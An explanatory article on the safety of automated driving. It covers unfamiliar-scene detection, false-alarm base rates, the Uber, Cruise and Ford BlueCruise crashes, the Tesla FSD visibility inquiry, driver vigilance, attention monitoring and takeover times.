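A self-driving car may encounter a scene unlike anything in its training. Engineers call noticing this out-of-distribution detection, and the method that needs the least extra computation uses the confidence scores that perception software already produces. For each object, the software divides 100% among the categories it has, perhaps 90% "car" and 10% "bicycle". Low confidence is a useful warning, but high confidence doesn't guarantee that the object is familiar, because the software may have to divide the full 100% even when none of its categories fits. For example, it could label a boat lying in the road 95% "car".

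Another method is to train several models separately and measure how much they disagree. If M models each predict a value yᵢ, and ȳ is their average, the disagreement is

D = √[(1/M) × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

Suppose five models each plan how far sideways the car should move in the next three seconds. On an empty road, their plans are 0.1, 0, −0.1, 0.1 and −0.1 metres, so D, the standard deviation, is about 0.09 metres. At the cones before the closed ramp, three models plan to carry straight on and two plan to move 3.5 metres across. D rises to about 1.7 metres, a clear sign of trouble. The car shouldn't average the plans, because a path 1.4 metres to the side might run straight into the cones. D can also stay low when the plans are wrong, because five models trained on the same recordings can all make the same mistake.

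Engineers can instead measure how far a scene lies from the training data. A neural network turns each scene into a list of numbers, called features, and engineers record the average μₖ and the usual spread σₖ of each feature during training. For a new scene with features zₖ, the distance is

d = √[Σ((zₖ − μₖ)/σₖ)²]

A simple form of the Mahalanobis distance divides each feature's deviation from its average by the amount it normally varies, squares the result, and adds up the squares. If a feature is off by 5, it adds 25 to the sum if it normally varies by 1, but only 0.25 if it normally varies by 10. The full version also allows for features that vary together.

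A large distance from the training data means that a scene is unfamiliar, not necessarily dangerous. A bus covered in a new advertisement may be far from the training data and still be safe to follow. The distance may also be small for a scene that is dangerous to misread, such as an officer waving traffic through a red light.

Lidar and radar can register a physical obstacle, such as a fallen boat, without identifying it, so the car does not always need to recognise what is in its way. But steam and drifting plastic bags can also look like obstacles, while a thin cable may return very little signal and floodwater may look like a flat road. Czarnecki mentions automated cars that drove over downed power lines and a pressurised fire hose.

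### Why most alarms are false

Even a very accurate detector gives mostly false alarms when hazards are rare. Suppose one scene in 100,000 is hazardous. The detector raises an alarm in 99% of hazardous scenes, and in only 0.1% of harmless ones. In ten million scenes, it would produce

100 hazardous scenes × 99% = 99 correct alarms

9,999,900 harmless scenes × 0.1% ≈ 10,000 false alarms

share of alarms that are correct = 99 / (99 + 10,000) ≈ 1%

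Whether this is acceptable depends on what the car does after an alarm. If a scene lasts ten seconds, each car would have a false alarm about every 2.8 hours of driving. If every car drove twelve hours a day, a fleet the size of Waymo's (4,488 cars) would have about 19,400 false alarms and 190 correct ones daily. If each alarm led to a 30-second request for remote help, staff would spend about 160 hours a day on the false ones. A large company could afford that, though passengers might lose patience. If each alarm made the car brake hard, there would be 19,400 needless hard stops a day, some with another car close behind.

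When only 1% of alarms are correct, braking hard is worthwhile only if it prevents at least about 100 times as much harm in a real emergency as a needless stop causes. That may well be true when a pedestrian is in the way, but probably not when the obstacle is a cardboard box.

Engineers can make the detector less sensitive, but then it misses more hazards. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall a hundredfold, to about 0.001%. If two detectors made independent errors, requiring them to agree would make about 91% of alarms correct and still catch 98% of hazards. But the same glare or fog can confuse both. Engineers can also match the response to the strength of the evidence, so that the car eases off the accelerator for a weak alarm and brakes hard only for a strong one. Or they can delay the response to see whether the alarm goes away.

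### The Uber crash in Tempe

Uber's test cars had such a delay in March 2018, when one of them killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo SUV with Uber's experimental self-driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel to supervise it.

According to the NTSB, radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph. The software then repeatedly changed its classification of her.

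| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Along the next lane or stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
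| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The software never classified the woman crossing the road as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her classification, it ignored her earlier positions when predicting her next movement, even though it had several seconds of evidence that something was crossing from left to right. It predicted that unknown objects would stay still, and that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would usually travel along it.

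At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was about 74 metres away. Braking at 7 m/s², the maximum Uber allowed the system, would have stopped it in about 29 metres. The changing labels were a sign that the software could not identify the object, and a system that treated them as a reason to slow down would have had room to do so.

By 1.2 seconds before impact, the software had detected the danger, but it was too late for the car to stop within the braking limits. The software then began what Uber called action suppression, a one-second pause in which it did not brake while it checked the hazard or waited for the operator to act. Uber told the NTSB that it had added the pause because of concerns about false alarms. The operator got no alert when the pause began.

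Even after the pause, the system would brake fully only if doing so would prevent the collision entirely. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Full braking at 7 m/s² from the start of the pause would have reduced the impact speed to below 20 mph, ignoring the time braking force takes to build up.

The Volvo's own emergency braking was inactive during Uber's tests. Its radar could have interfered with the self-driving system's sensors, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. This left the operator as the only protection against a late or mistaken decision by the software. The operator, who was streaming a television show on a phone, looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. The operator began to steer 0.02 seconds before the impact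 and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

The NTSB also criticised Uber's supervision. The company had removed the second operator from its test cars and rarely checked the camera footage of the remaining one. After the crash, Uber brought back the second operator, made the software keep an object's history when its label changed, and allowed maximum braking to soften an unavoidable collision.

Prosecutors brought no criminal charges against the company, as Streetsblog California (2019) reported. They charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020. The operator pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in 2023, and a judge imposed three years of supervised probation.

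### Tesla's cameras in glare and dust

A system also needs to detect when its sensors become unreliable. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) uses only cameras to monitor the road ahead. When the company began dropping radar in mid-2021, it introduced software to detect when conditions such as glare or dust had degraded the cameras' view, so that the car could warn the driver.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes investigators reviewed, Tesla's FSD software failed to detect the poor visibility or gave no alert until just before impact. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of those FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Just Auto reports that the agency is examining six other crashes for a possible connection.

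Glare is a common hazard, so a detector for it has a much easier base-rate problem than the one above, and engineers can collect plenty of examples. A false alarm also does relatively little harm, since the car only asks its supervising driver to pay attention. Drivers would learn to ignore warnings that came too often, but that can't justify a warning that comes too late to use.

Tesla began work on an improved detector on 28 June 2024, the day after it submitted a report on the fatal November 2023 crash. According to Tesla's analysis, the improvement might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it. Tesla also described gaps in its crash data, which the investigators think may have led to under-reporting. The nine crashes don't show how often the detector fails, because some crashes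 may be missing and the count excludes cases where a warning came in time.

In March 2026 the agency upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, a step it must take before it can seek a recall. The inquiry now covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to NHTSA (2026). In July investigators sent Tesla a 24-part request about the system's possible failure to warn drivers in time (NHTSA, *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). They demanded an internal document called "Radar Saves Us", according to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026). The title is suggestive, but it doesn't establish that radar would have prevented any of the crashes. In August NHTSA gave Tesla more time for some of its answers (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). By early December the agency had announced neither a recall nor an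 end to the inquiry.

### Slow down, stop, pull over or ask

After a car detects a problem, slowing down is usually the best first response, because it gains time and does little harm if the alarm is false. At the closed ramp, the car is 280 metres from the cones and would reach them in about ten seconds at 100 km/h. If it brakes gently to 50 km/h, at 3 m/s², it takes about 18 seconds. The software gets more views of the scene, and a person has nearly twice as long to respond to a request for help. The car can also still stop comfortably before the cones.

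Stopping in the lane is the simplest minimal risk manoeuvre because the car doesn't have to find a path elsewhere. It works well on a quiet street, but on a freeway, a driver approaching from behind at 100 km/h needs about 97 metres to stop, assuming 1.5 seconds to react and hard braking at 7 m/s². If fog limits the view to 60 metres, that driver will hit the stationary car unless there is room to steer around it. Fog can therefore both give an automated car a reason to stop and make stopping more dangerous. Some places are bad for stopping in any weather, such as a level crossing, a road with rising floodwater or over a smoking manhole.

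Pulling over takes the car out of traffic, but the car has to do it with the same sensors and software that have just had trouble with the situation. It also needs a safe place to stop. At the closed ramp, the worker is directing everyone else onto the hard shoulder, so stopping there could block them.

A person in the driver's seat or a control centre can supply judgement that the software lacks. But the car has to stay safe until that person responds, and they may not. A sensible system would slow down, ask for help, and keep a safe stopping place within reach while it waits.

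### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

A car can also make things worse by moving again after it has stopped. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car braked, but hit her and stopped with her underneath. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph, before stopping again. She survived with serious injuries.

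The software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and Cruise had programmed its cars to pull out of traffic after some minor collisions. An engineering analysis that Cruise commissioned found that one camera captured the woman's legs after the impact, but the software did not track her.

She had been in front of the car a moment earlier and had not walked away, so losing track of her should have been a reason to stay still. A human driver might not have avoided the initial collision either, but would probably have known that someone could be under the car. Waymo's software made a similar mistake in 2026, when a car stopped following a police officer's directions after losing sight of the officer.

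Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 and changed the software so that they would stay put after more kinds of collision. The earlier rule had cars pull over so that they wouldn't block the road. Stationary robotaxis had obstructed fire crews in San Francisco that year, and a car that stays put after every minor collision will sometimes block an ambulance. But when the software can't distinguish a scraped bumper from a person trapped under the car, the car should stay still and call for help, because blocking a lane is usually much less harmful than dragging someone.

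## Keeping a supervising driver attentive

Partial automation relies on a supervising driver to notice trouble unprompted. At the closed ramp, that driver has about ten seconds to see the cones, realise the car isn't going to avoid them, and act. This is plenty of time for someone watching the road, but it is hard to keep a person watching through hours of driving in which nothing goes wrong. Psychologists were studying that problem long before cars could steer themselves.

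### Why watching is harder than driving

In the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated why radar operators missed signals during long watches. Volunteers watched a pointer that jumped one step a second around a blank clock face. Twelve times each half-hour it jumped two steps at once, and they had to press a key when they saw this. A double jump was easy to see, but the volunteers missed about 15% of them in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in the rest of a two-hour session. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. It largely went away when people alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest.

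Mackworth's percentages don't transfer directly to driving, since a road gives people more to look at than a pointer does. But automation makes the driver's job more like the clock test. Someone steering by hand makes small corrections all the time, and if their attention lapses, the car soon drifts towards the edge of the lane. With the system on, the car stays centred anyway, so a lapse has no visible effect until the system makes a mistake.

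In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar problem in industrial control rooms. Designers automate a process partly because they consider the human operator unreliable, and then expect that operator to watch the automation and take over when it fails. By then the operator is out of practice, and the failure has probably come in unusual conditions that call for more skill than normal running. Bainbridge concluded that the best automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most spending on operator training. Airlines can send pilots to a simulator to practise rare failures, but few car owners have anything similar.

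People are also more likely to miss hazards when hazards are rare, even if they are watching the road. The NTSB describes two laboratory experiments with short clips of road scenes. In one, half of the clips contained a hazard, and people reached 80% accuracy after seeing less than half a second of footage. In the other, only 1% of the clips contained a hazard, and people missed 57% of the hazards, although they were sudden and obvious. The experiments differed in other ways, so comparing the two figures gives only a rough idea of how much rarity matters.

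### How a better system can make a less safe car

A failure of the system is dangerous when the driver also fails to catch it. The rate at which this happens is

missed failures per mile = system failures per mile × share of failures that the driver misses

In a hypothetical example, a system fails once per 1,000 miles, which keeps its driver alert enough to catch 99.9% of the failures. Engineers then improve the system so that it fails once per 10,000 miles, and the driver relaxes and catches only 98%.

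Before: 1/1,000 × 0.001 = 1 missed failure per 1,000,000 miles

After: 1/10,000 × 0.02 = 1 missed failure per 500,000 miles

The system is ten times better, but the car and driver together miss twice as many failures. The driver would have had to catch 99% of the system's failures to break even. Further improvement eventually solves the problem, because a system that almost never fails is safe even with a poor supervisor. The numbers in the last two rows of this table are also invented.

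| System failures | Share the driver misses | Missed failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per 1,000 miles | 0.1% | 1 per 1 million miles |
| 1 per 10,000 miles | 2% | 1 per 500,000 miles |
| 1 per 100,000 miles | 20% | 1 per 500,000 miles |
| 1 per 10 million miles | 50% | 1 per 20 million miles |

Drivers could not discover any of this from their own experience. Someone who drives 10,000 miles a year in the improved car encounters one failure a year and misses one in fifty, so they miss a failure once every 50 years on average. Each year without a crash makes looking away seem safer.

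*Safety Drivers for Robocars*, a 2018 blog post about the people who supervise test cars, says a merely good system may be more dangerous than either ordinary cruise control or an excellent system, and calls this a possible "valley of danger". Drivers using cruise control stay alert because they have to correct it every few miles, while an excellent system hardly needs them. This is plausible, but frequent failures don't guarantee attention. The post says Uber's test cars reportedly needed one intervention every 13 miles, and the operator in the Tempe crash was still streaming a television show.

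The formula needs the driver's miss rate at the moments when the system fails, which may differ from the average. The blog post expects the two kinds of error to be roughly independent, or even to offset each other, because people concentrate harder in complicated traffic. They can also coincide, as when low sun dazzles the camera and the driver together. Suppose that 90% of failures happen in good visibility, where the driver misses 0.1% of them, and 10% happen in glare, where the driver misses 5%. The overall share is then

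0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%

This is almost six times the figure for good visibility, so a company that tested its drivers only on clear days would badly overestimate them.

Companies that test self-driving cars can improve supervision by putting two people in the car. A second person makes the work less boring and can watch the road while the first takes a short break, like Mackworth's rest periods. Someone driving alone in a partially automated car doesn't have this help.

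### Crashing with eyes on the hazard

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) tested whether drivers who keep watching the road also act when they need to. The 106 participants, all Volvo employees, supervised a Volvo that drove itself around a test track at up to 70 km/h, following another car. After 30 minutes of highly reliable driving, the car in front swerved and revealed either a stationary dummy car or a full rubbish bag about three seconds ahead. In the first of the three experiments, the Volvo avoided the obstacle by itself. In the other two, the 76 drivers had to brake or steer to avoid it.

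All the drivers knew that they had to supervise the car and could override it at any time. In the second and third experiments, they got warnings if they looked away too much, and some also had to keep their hands on the wheel. Drivers in the third experiment had attended a lesson about a week earlier on the system's limits and when they might have to act. The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the obstacle while looking at it.

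The researchers blame a mismatch between what drivers expected and what the car could do. After half an hour of smooth driving, the drivers who hit the obstacle saw it but did not realise in time that they had to deal with it themselves. Most drivers avoided it, so supervision often worked even in this difficult test.

With only 76 drivers, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 39%. The result may also exaggerate the problem on public roads, because the track had no other traffic, a backup safety driver was in the car, and employees may place unusual trust in their own company's technology. Any contact counted as a crash, although a driver might reasonably choose to run over a rubbish bag. The experiments also had no group driving manually, so we don't know how many of the 21 would have hit the obstacle if they had been driving themselves.

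*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (2026) includes that comparison in a driving simulator, under day and night conditions. Drivers began their first relevant manoeuvre later with hands-off partial automation than in manual driving, and with less time left before a collision. Most manual drivers acted in anticipation of the hazard. The researchers found no consistent difference in when drivers first looked at the hazards, so the delay seems to arise mainly between looking and acting. This fits the test-track results, though drivers in a simulator know they can't get hurt.

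### Attention over weeks of use

Drivers may supervise a system well at first, but a half-hour experiment can't show what happens once they are used to it. *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior* (Strayer, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) combined an experiment on real roads with surveys and several weeks of observation in everyday driving. The participants, who had never used partial automation, drove on two interstates near Salt Lake City. In the first session, they paid more attention to their surroundings with the system on than when driving manually. New users may watch closely because they don't yet trust the car, in which case their attention would fade as trust grew.

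Researchers from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a safety group funded by American insurers, and from MIT have also studied how drivers' behaviour changes as they get used to a system. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025) examined four-week trials of Volvo's Pilot Assist. In an earlier trial with a Volvo S90, by the second part of the month drivers had become more likely to do things that took their eyes and hands off driving when using the system than when driving manually. According to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, some drivers multitasked more as they grew comfortable with the technology, while others were more distracted from the start.

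The NTSB says that drivers did considerably more things unrelated to driving with a newer system that steered for longer without interruption than with an older one from the same carmaker. This resembles the reversal in the invented numbers above, but different people used each system, so personal habits may account for some of the gap.

Drivers also tend to think this behaviour is safe. In *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*, Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli surveyed regular users of systems from General Motors, Nissan and Tesla. Users of all three said they were more likely to do other things with the system on, and believed this was safer than doing them while driving manually. Between 12% and 52%, depending on the system, were comfortable treating the car as fully self-driving, although none of the three systems makes it so.

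Longer glances away from the road can slow a driver's response to a hazard and make a crash more likely. In a simulator study of manual driving that the NTSB cites, a hazard appeared about 2.5 seconds ahead just after drivers looked back at the road. Those who had looked away for less than 1.1 seconds responded in 1.5 seconds on average and never crashed. After glances of more than 1.6 seconds, the average response took 2 seconds and collisions were more common. Looking away more often doesn't always cause crashes, however, and drivers may choose to do it on empty, straight roads.

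### What driver monitoring can detect

Carmakers try to counter inattention with driver monitoring systems, which estimate from a driver's behaviour whether they are paying attention and warn them when they seem not to be. The older method uses a sensor in the steering column to detect the small turning force that a hand applies to the wheel. This reveals little about attention, since a driver can hold the wheel while reading a phone. The sensor can also miss a hand that rests on the wheel without turning it. When a Tesla crashed near Williston, Florida, in 2016, Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes and had detected the driver's force on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds.

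A camera gives more direct evidence of attention. In Ford's BlueCruise, a camera on top of the steering column films the driver's face. Software estimates head position and gaze direction, and assigns the gaze to a zone such as the windscreen, instrument panel or central touchscreen. Only looking at the windscreen counts as attentive. In the version on the two Fords that crashed in 2024, a warning appeared after the driver had looked elsewhere for five seconds. If the driver still didn't look up, the system added sounds and vibration, and finally braked the car to about 6 mph or a stop. As with a minimal risk manoeuvre, this can leave a slow or stationary car in a traffic lane.

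Even a camera can locate the driver's gaze only roughly. Ford's camera software has a maximum error of about 4.1 degrees. At the bottom of the windscreen, 36 inches from the driver's eyes, this amounts to

36 × tan(4.1°) ≈ 2.6 inches

which is usually good enough to distinguish the windscreen from the touchscreen. At 50 metres the same angle covers about 3.6 metres, or roughly the width of a lane. Software that knows only this angle can't be sure whether the driver is looking at a stopped car or at the empty lane beside it.

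A more accurate camera would still measure only where the driver is looking, and a driver whose mind has wandered can stare straight down the road. To supervise the car, the driver has to look at the hazard, understand that the car won't handle it, and respond in time. The test-track drivers who crashed while watching the obstacle would have passed any check that covered only their eyes and hands.

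### How drivers adapt to warnings

Warnings change drivers' behaviour, though not always as designers want. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) gave 14 drivers with no experience of partial automation a Tesla Model 3 for a month each. Autopilot in these cars monitored drivers by checking for steering force and did not use the driver-facing camera. If it detected too little force, it showed a message and a flashing light, then added sounds. If the driver still did not respond, it slowed the car and became unavailable for the rest of the trip (a lockout).

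The drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles. All but 72 of these ended at the first, silent stage. The table gives estimated rates for the first and last weeks, along with the number of lockouts.

| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First-stage warnings only, per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Escalated warnings, per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
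| Lockouts | 9 | 1 |

Drivers learned to respond to the first warning before it escalated, but they also spent more time looking away and doing other things between warnings. In the recordings around first-stage warnings, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points from the first week to the fourth. Drivers had learned how long they could ignore the road before they had to nudge the wheel. In about 3% of cases, they nudged it with a knee or another part of the body.

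Lockouts fell from nine in the first week to one in the fourth, which suggests that people will change their behaviour to avoid losing the system. This evidence is weak, because one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts. Every car also had the lockout, so the study can't separate its effect from the effects of the warnings or growing familiarity. A better test would randomly assign some drivers to cars without the lockout.

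Many of the warnings were also false alarms. Where the video was clear enough to check, the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel before 52% of the first-stage warnings. A driver who gets a warning every few miles despite holding the wheel may reasonably conclude that the warnings have more to do with the sensor than with safety. Mueller and colleagues conclude, more hopefully, that stricter limits could teach people safer habits, since they learn a system's limits so readily. But drivers learn to satisfy whatever the system measures, so this depends on it measuring something close to attention.

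### The BlueCruise crash in San Antonio

Both fatal Ford crashes the NTSB investigated involved 2022 Mustang Mach-Es with BlueCruise in its hands-free mode. In San Antonio, on the night of 24 February 2024, one of them hit a Honda CR-V that was stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 10. The road was straight, dry and lit, and the Honda was in view for 1,300 feet, or about 12 seconds at the Ford's speed. Shortly before the crash, another driver had changed lanes quickly to avoid the Honda.

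If a driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes hard at 7 m/s², a car at 74.7 mph needs about 430 feet to stop. In principle, the Ford driver could therefore have looked away for the first eight seconds and still stopped in time. The true margin was smaller, because drivers take longer to realise that a car ahead is stationary than to see it, especially at night when other traffic is moving freely.

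The driver was following directions on the central touchscreen to a charging station. The monitoring system recorded where the driver looked during the five seconds before impact.

| Where the driver looked | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Touchscreen | 1.4 |
| Road | 0.4 |
| Touchscreen | 1.6 |
| Road | 0.4 |
| Touchscreen | 1.0 |
| Road | 0.2 |

Each glance at the touchscreen lasted less than two seconds, the maximum NHTSA recommends for a single glance in its design guidelines for in-car devices, but together the glances took up four of the last five seconds. Ford had programmed the warning timer to restart whenever the software detected the driver looking ahead for at least 0.2 seconds. The system therefore gave no warning during those five seconds and recorded the driver as attentive, with medium to high confidence.

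Under that rule, a driver could repeatedly look away for 4.9 seconds and glance at the road for 0.2 seconds, spending 96% of the time looking elsewhere without triggering a warning. The San Antonio driver looked away for longer at first, and got warnings 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. The NTSB estimates that the driver's eyes were off the road for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

The car did not brake or steer to avoid the Honda either. Above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control ignores vehicles that its sensors have never registered as moving. Ford chose this limit to avoid false alarms, because the sensors can mistake signs and bridges for stopped cars. Automatic emergency braking was switched on, but it acts only when the camera and radar together detect an obstacle with high confidence. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current systems of this kind to detect a stationary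 car with that much confidence in such conditions.

In effect, the driver was the only protection against a stationary car, a hazard that Ford's engineers had foreseen. The owner's manual gave general warnings but did not mention the 65 mph limit. A driver who had often felt the car slow behind moving traffic could easily expect it to slow for a stopped car too. But the NTSB considered this driver familiar with BlueCruise and blamed overreliance rather than ignorance.

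The Honda driver's drinking may also have contributed to the crash. The driver, who died, had a blood alcohol level about four times that at which Texas presumes a person to be intoxicated. The NTSB could not establish why the Honda had stopped. It found no sign that the Ford driver was intoxicated.

### The BlueCruise crash in Philadelphia

Eight days later, at 3:16 in the morning, a Ford Mach-E hit a Hyundai Elantra at 72.4 mph on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, in a work zone with a 45 mph limit. The Elantra's driver had stopped behind a broken-down Toyota Prius in the left lane to help. The crash killed the Prius driver, who was standing beside the Elantra, and the Elantra driver, who was getting out. As in San Antonio, neither the Mach-E's driver nor its software had braked or steered.

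The monitoring system recorded this driver as looking at the windscreen throughout the last five seconds and rated the driver as attentive with high confidence. But a photo from the same camera, taken two seconds before impact, shows the edge of a dark rectangular object that looks like a phone in the driver's left hand, at the top of the steering wheel.

NTSB investigators recreated the Philadelphia driver's position in another Mach-E and had a person look at a phone held in the same place. Whether the phone was upright or sideways, the software classified the person as looking at the windscreen. The camera faces the driver from the steering column, so it can't see an object between the top of the wheel and the road, and the software couldn't distinguish looking at the phone from looking through the windscreen behind it. The investigators never gained access to the driver's phone, so the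 NTSB describes phone use only as likely.

The driver was also drunk. The NTSB estimates that the driver's blood alcohol level was 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL at the time of the crash, when Pennsylvania presumes impairment at 0.08, and says that cannabis may have made the impairment worse. Ford's monitoring system was not designed to detect either. A driver in this state might have crashed without any automation, so this case is weaker evidence than the San Antonio case that supervising a system causes inattention.

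Speed reduced the time available to respond. With a clear view, the driver could have seen the Elantra from at least 524 feet away, leaving about five seconds to reach it at 71 mph or nearly eight at 45 mph. Another car ahead of the Ford swerved around the stopped vehicles, so the driver's actual sight distance was probably shorter. Under the same assumptions as before, a car needs about 405 feet to stop from 72.4 mph and about 195 feet from 45 mph.

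BlueCruise allowed this speed. Ford offers a function that adjusts cruising speed to the posted limit, but it did not require BlueCruise drivers to switch it on, and the NTSB concluded that this driver had not. Even with the function on, a driver could set the car to exceed the limit by up to 20 mph, which would have allowed 65 mph in the work zone. The NTSB named the driver's impairment and distraction as the probable cause, and the excessive speed and Ford's failure to restrict it as contributing factors.

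### Stricter monitoring and shared steering

Carmakers don't need new technology to correct much of what the NTSB criticised in Ford's monitoring. Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety, expects a warning when the driver looks away for three seconds continuously, and another when shorter glances away add up to ten seconds within 30 seconds. The driver must look ahead for two seconds to restart the count. To earn the top ratings, a system must also detect a phone in the driver's hand near the top of the wheel.

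The San Antonio driver's total of 14 to 20 seconds exceeded that ten-second limit, but the warning might not have come in time, because the driver may have looked ahead for two seconds between the two alerts and so restarted the count. Even under the stricter rule, a driver could alternate 2.9 seconds of looking away with two seconds of looking ahead, trigger neither warning, and spend 59% of the time not watching the road. That is far better than 96%, and two seconds is long enough to notice most things, but it is still far from constant supervision.

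The European Union has required distraction warnings in all new cars since July 2026. The United States has no equivalent standard, but the NTSB called for one in March 2026 (NTSB, 2026). It also asked Ford to make its driver-monitoring system count repeated short glances and recognise when an object such as a phone is in the driver's line of sight. It also asked Ford to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use and to allow less speeding.

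Another approach is to give the driver more to do. Some systems let the driver steer along with the software, using little force and without switching it off. The car then holds its lane less precisely, and because drivers can feel this, they rely on the system less. The NTSB cites research in which shared steering kept drivers more engaged. But it works only if drivers keep their hands on the wheel, so Ford could not use it in BlueCruise's hands-free mode.

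## Handing control from the system to the driver

Under conditional automation, safety depends on how quickly and well a driver can respond to a takeover request after not watching the road for minutes or hours.

### From the chime to steady driving

Suppose the Level 3 car approaching the closed ramp sounds its chime when the cones are 280 metres away. The driver has to notice the chime, put down the phone and look up, then work out what the cones and the waving worker mean, choose between braking and changing lanes, and turn the wheel or press a pedal. These steps can overlap, since a driver can reach for the wheel while still making sense of the scene. After the driver takes over, it takes several more seconds for the car to move as steadily as it would with someone who had been driving all along.

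Takeover time runs from the system's request that the driver take over to the driver's first deliberate control input. Researchers usually define that input as turning the steering wheel more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal through more than 10% of its travel. The time budget runs from the request to the moment the car would reach the hazard, and depends on the car's speed and how far ahead the system recognises the problem. Researchers assess the quality of the driving that follows separately, by how hard the driver brakes, how steadily the car holds its lane and how close it comes to hitting something.

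Drivers can take over quickly and still respond poorly. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which some drivers pressed the brake and then did nothing else to avoid a collision. By the usual definition, those drivers had taken over. Liang and colleagues note in their review that the time people need to return their hands to the wheel changes little between situations, perhaps because the movement is largely a reflex. Much of the variation in takeover time therefore probably comes from understanding the scene and choosing what to do.

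The distance a driver needs in order to stop is

distance = v × t + v² / (2a)

where v is the speed, t is the takeover time and a is the braking rate. At 100 km/h, a driver who takes over in 2.7 seconds has used 75 of the 280 metres and can stop gently. Someone who takes 5.4 seconds can still just stop at a comfortable 3 m/s², and someone who takes more than 8.1 seconds can't stop before the cones even by braking hard at 7 m/s². All this assumes that the system recognises the closure at 280 metres and keeps its speed while it waits.

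### Averages and slow drivers

In the simulator study *"Take Over!"* (2013), Christian Gold and colleagues gave drivers travelling at 120 km/h a takeover request either five or seven seconds before they would reach an obstacle. Drivers given five seconds took over sooner, in 2.10 seconds on average compared with 2.89, but drove less well afterwards. Many later experiments adopted seven seconds as a standard time budget, although Gold and colleagues had found that drivers still had a poor grasp of the situation with that much time.

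*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of Level 2 automation or higher. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, and times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. This range exaggerates how scattered the evidence is. *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Ayoub, Du and colleagues, 2021) reanalysed the 520 figures behind it and found that about 71% were three seconds or less and only one exceeded 8.7 seconds.

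These figures also don't show how slow the slowest people were, because each is an average over everyone in one experimental condition. If nine people take over in two seconds and a tenth takes twelve, the condition enters the meta-analysis as three seconds. Martens and Zhang, who also co-wrote the meta-analysis, warned in *Transition from automated to manual driving* (2020) that individual times could have been much longer than the averages, and that collisions are outliers in the distribution.

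In a simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017), 26 drivers travelling at 70 mph were asked to take over when there was no emergency and could take as long as they liked. Individual response times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. A driver who first finishes a paragraph and adjusts the seat might respond much sooner to an urgent alarm, so the upper figure reflects willingness as well as ability. But it is a realistic guide to what people do when they don't yet know why they are being asked to take over.

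At 70 mph, a car covers 31.3 metres every second.

| Time | Distance at 70 mph |
|---|---|
| 1.9 seconds (fastest in Eriksson and Stanton) | 59 metres |
| 2.7 seconds (average in the meta-analysis) | 85 metres |
| 7 seconds (common time budget) | 219 metres |
| 10 seconds | 313 metres |
| 25.7 seconds (slowest in Eriksson and Stanton) | 804 metres |

Designing for the average driver would leave many people too little time to take over. Suppose takeover times follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, and half of drivers take over within 2.5 seconds. The table compares two hypothetical groups of drivers, a consistent group in which the standard deviation of the logarithm of takeover time is 0.5 and a varied group in which it is 0.8.

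| Seconds since the request | Consistent group not yet in control | Varied group not yet in control |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 36% | 41% |
| 5 | 8.3% | 19% |
| 7 | 2.0% | 9.9% |
| 10 | 0.28% | 4.2% |

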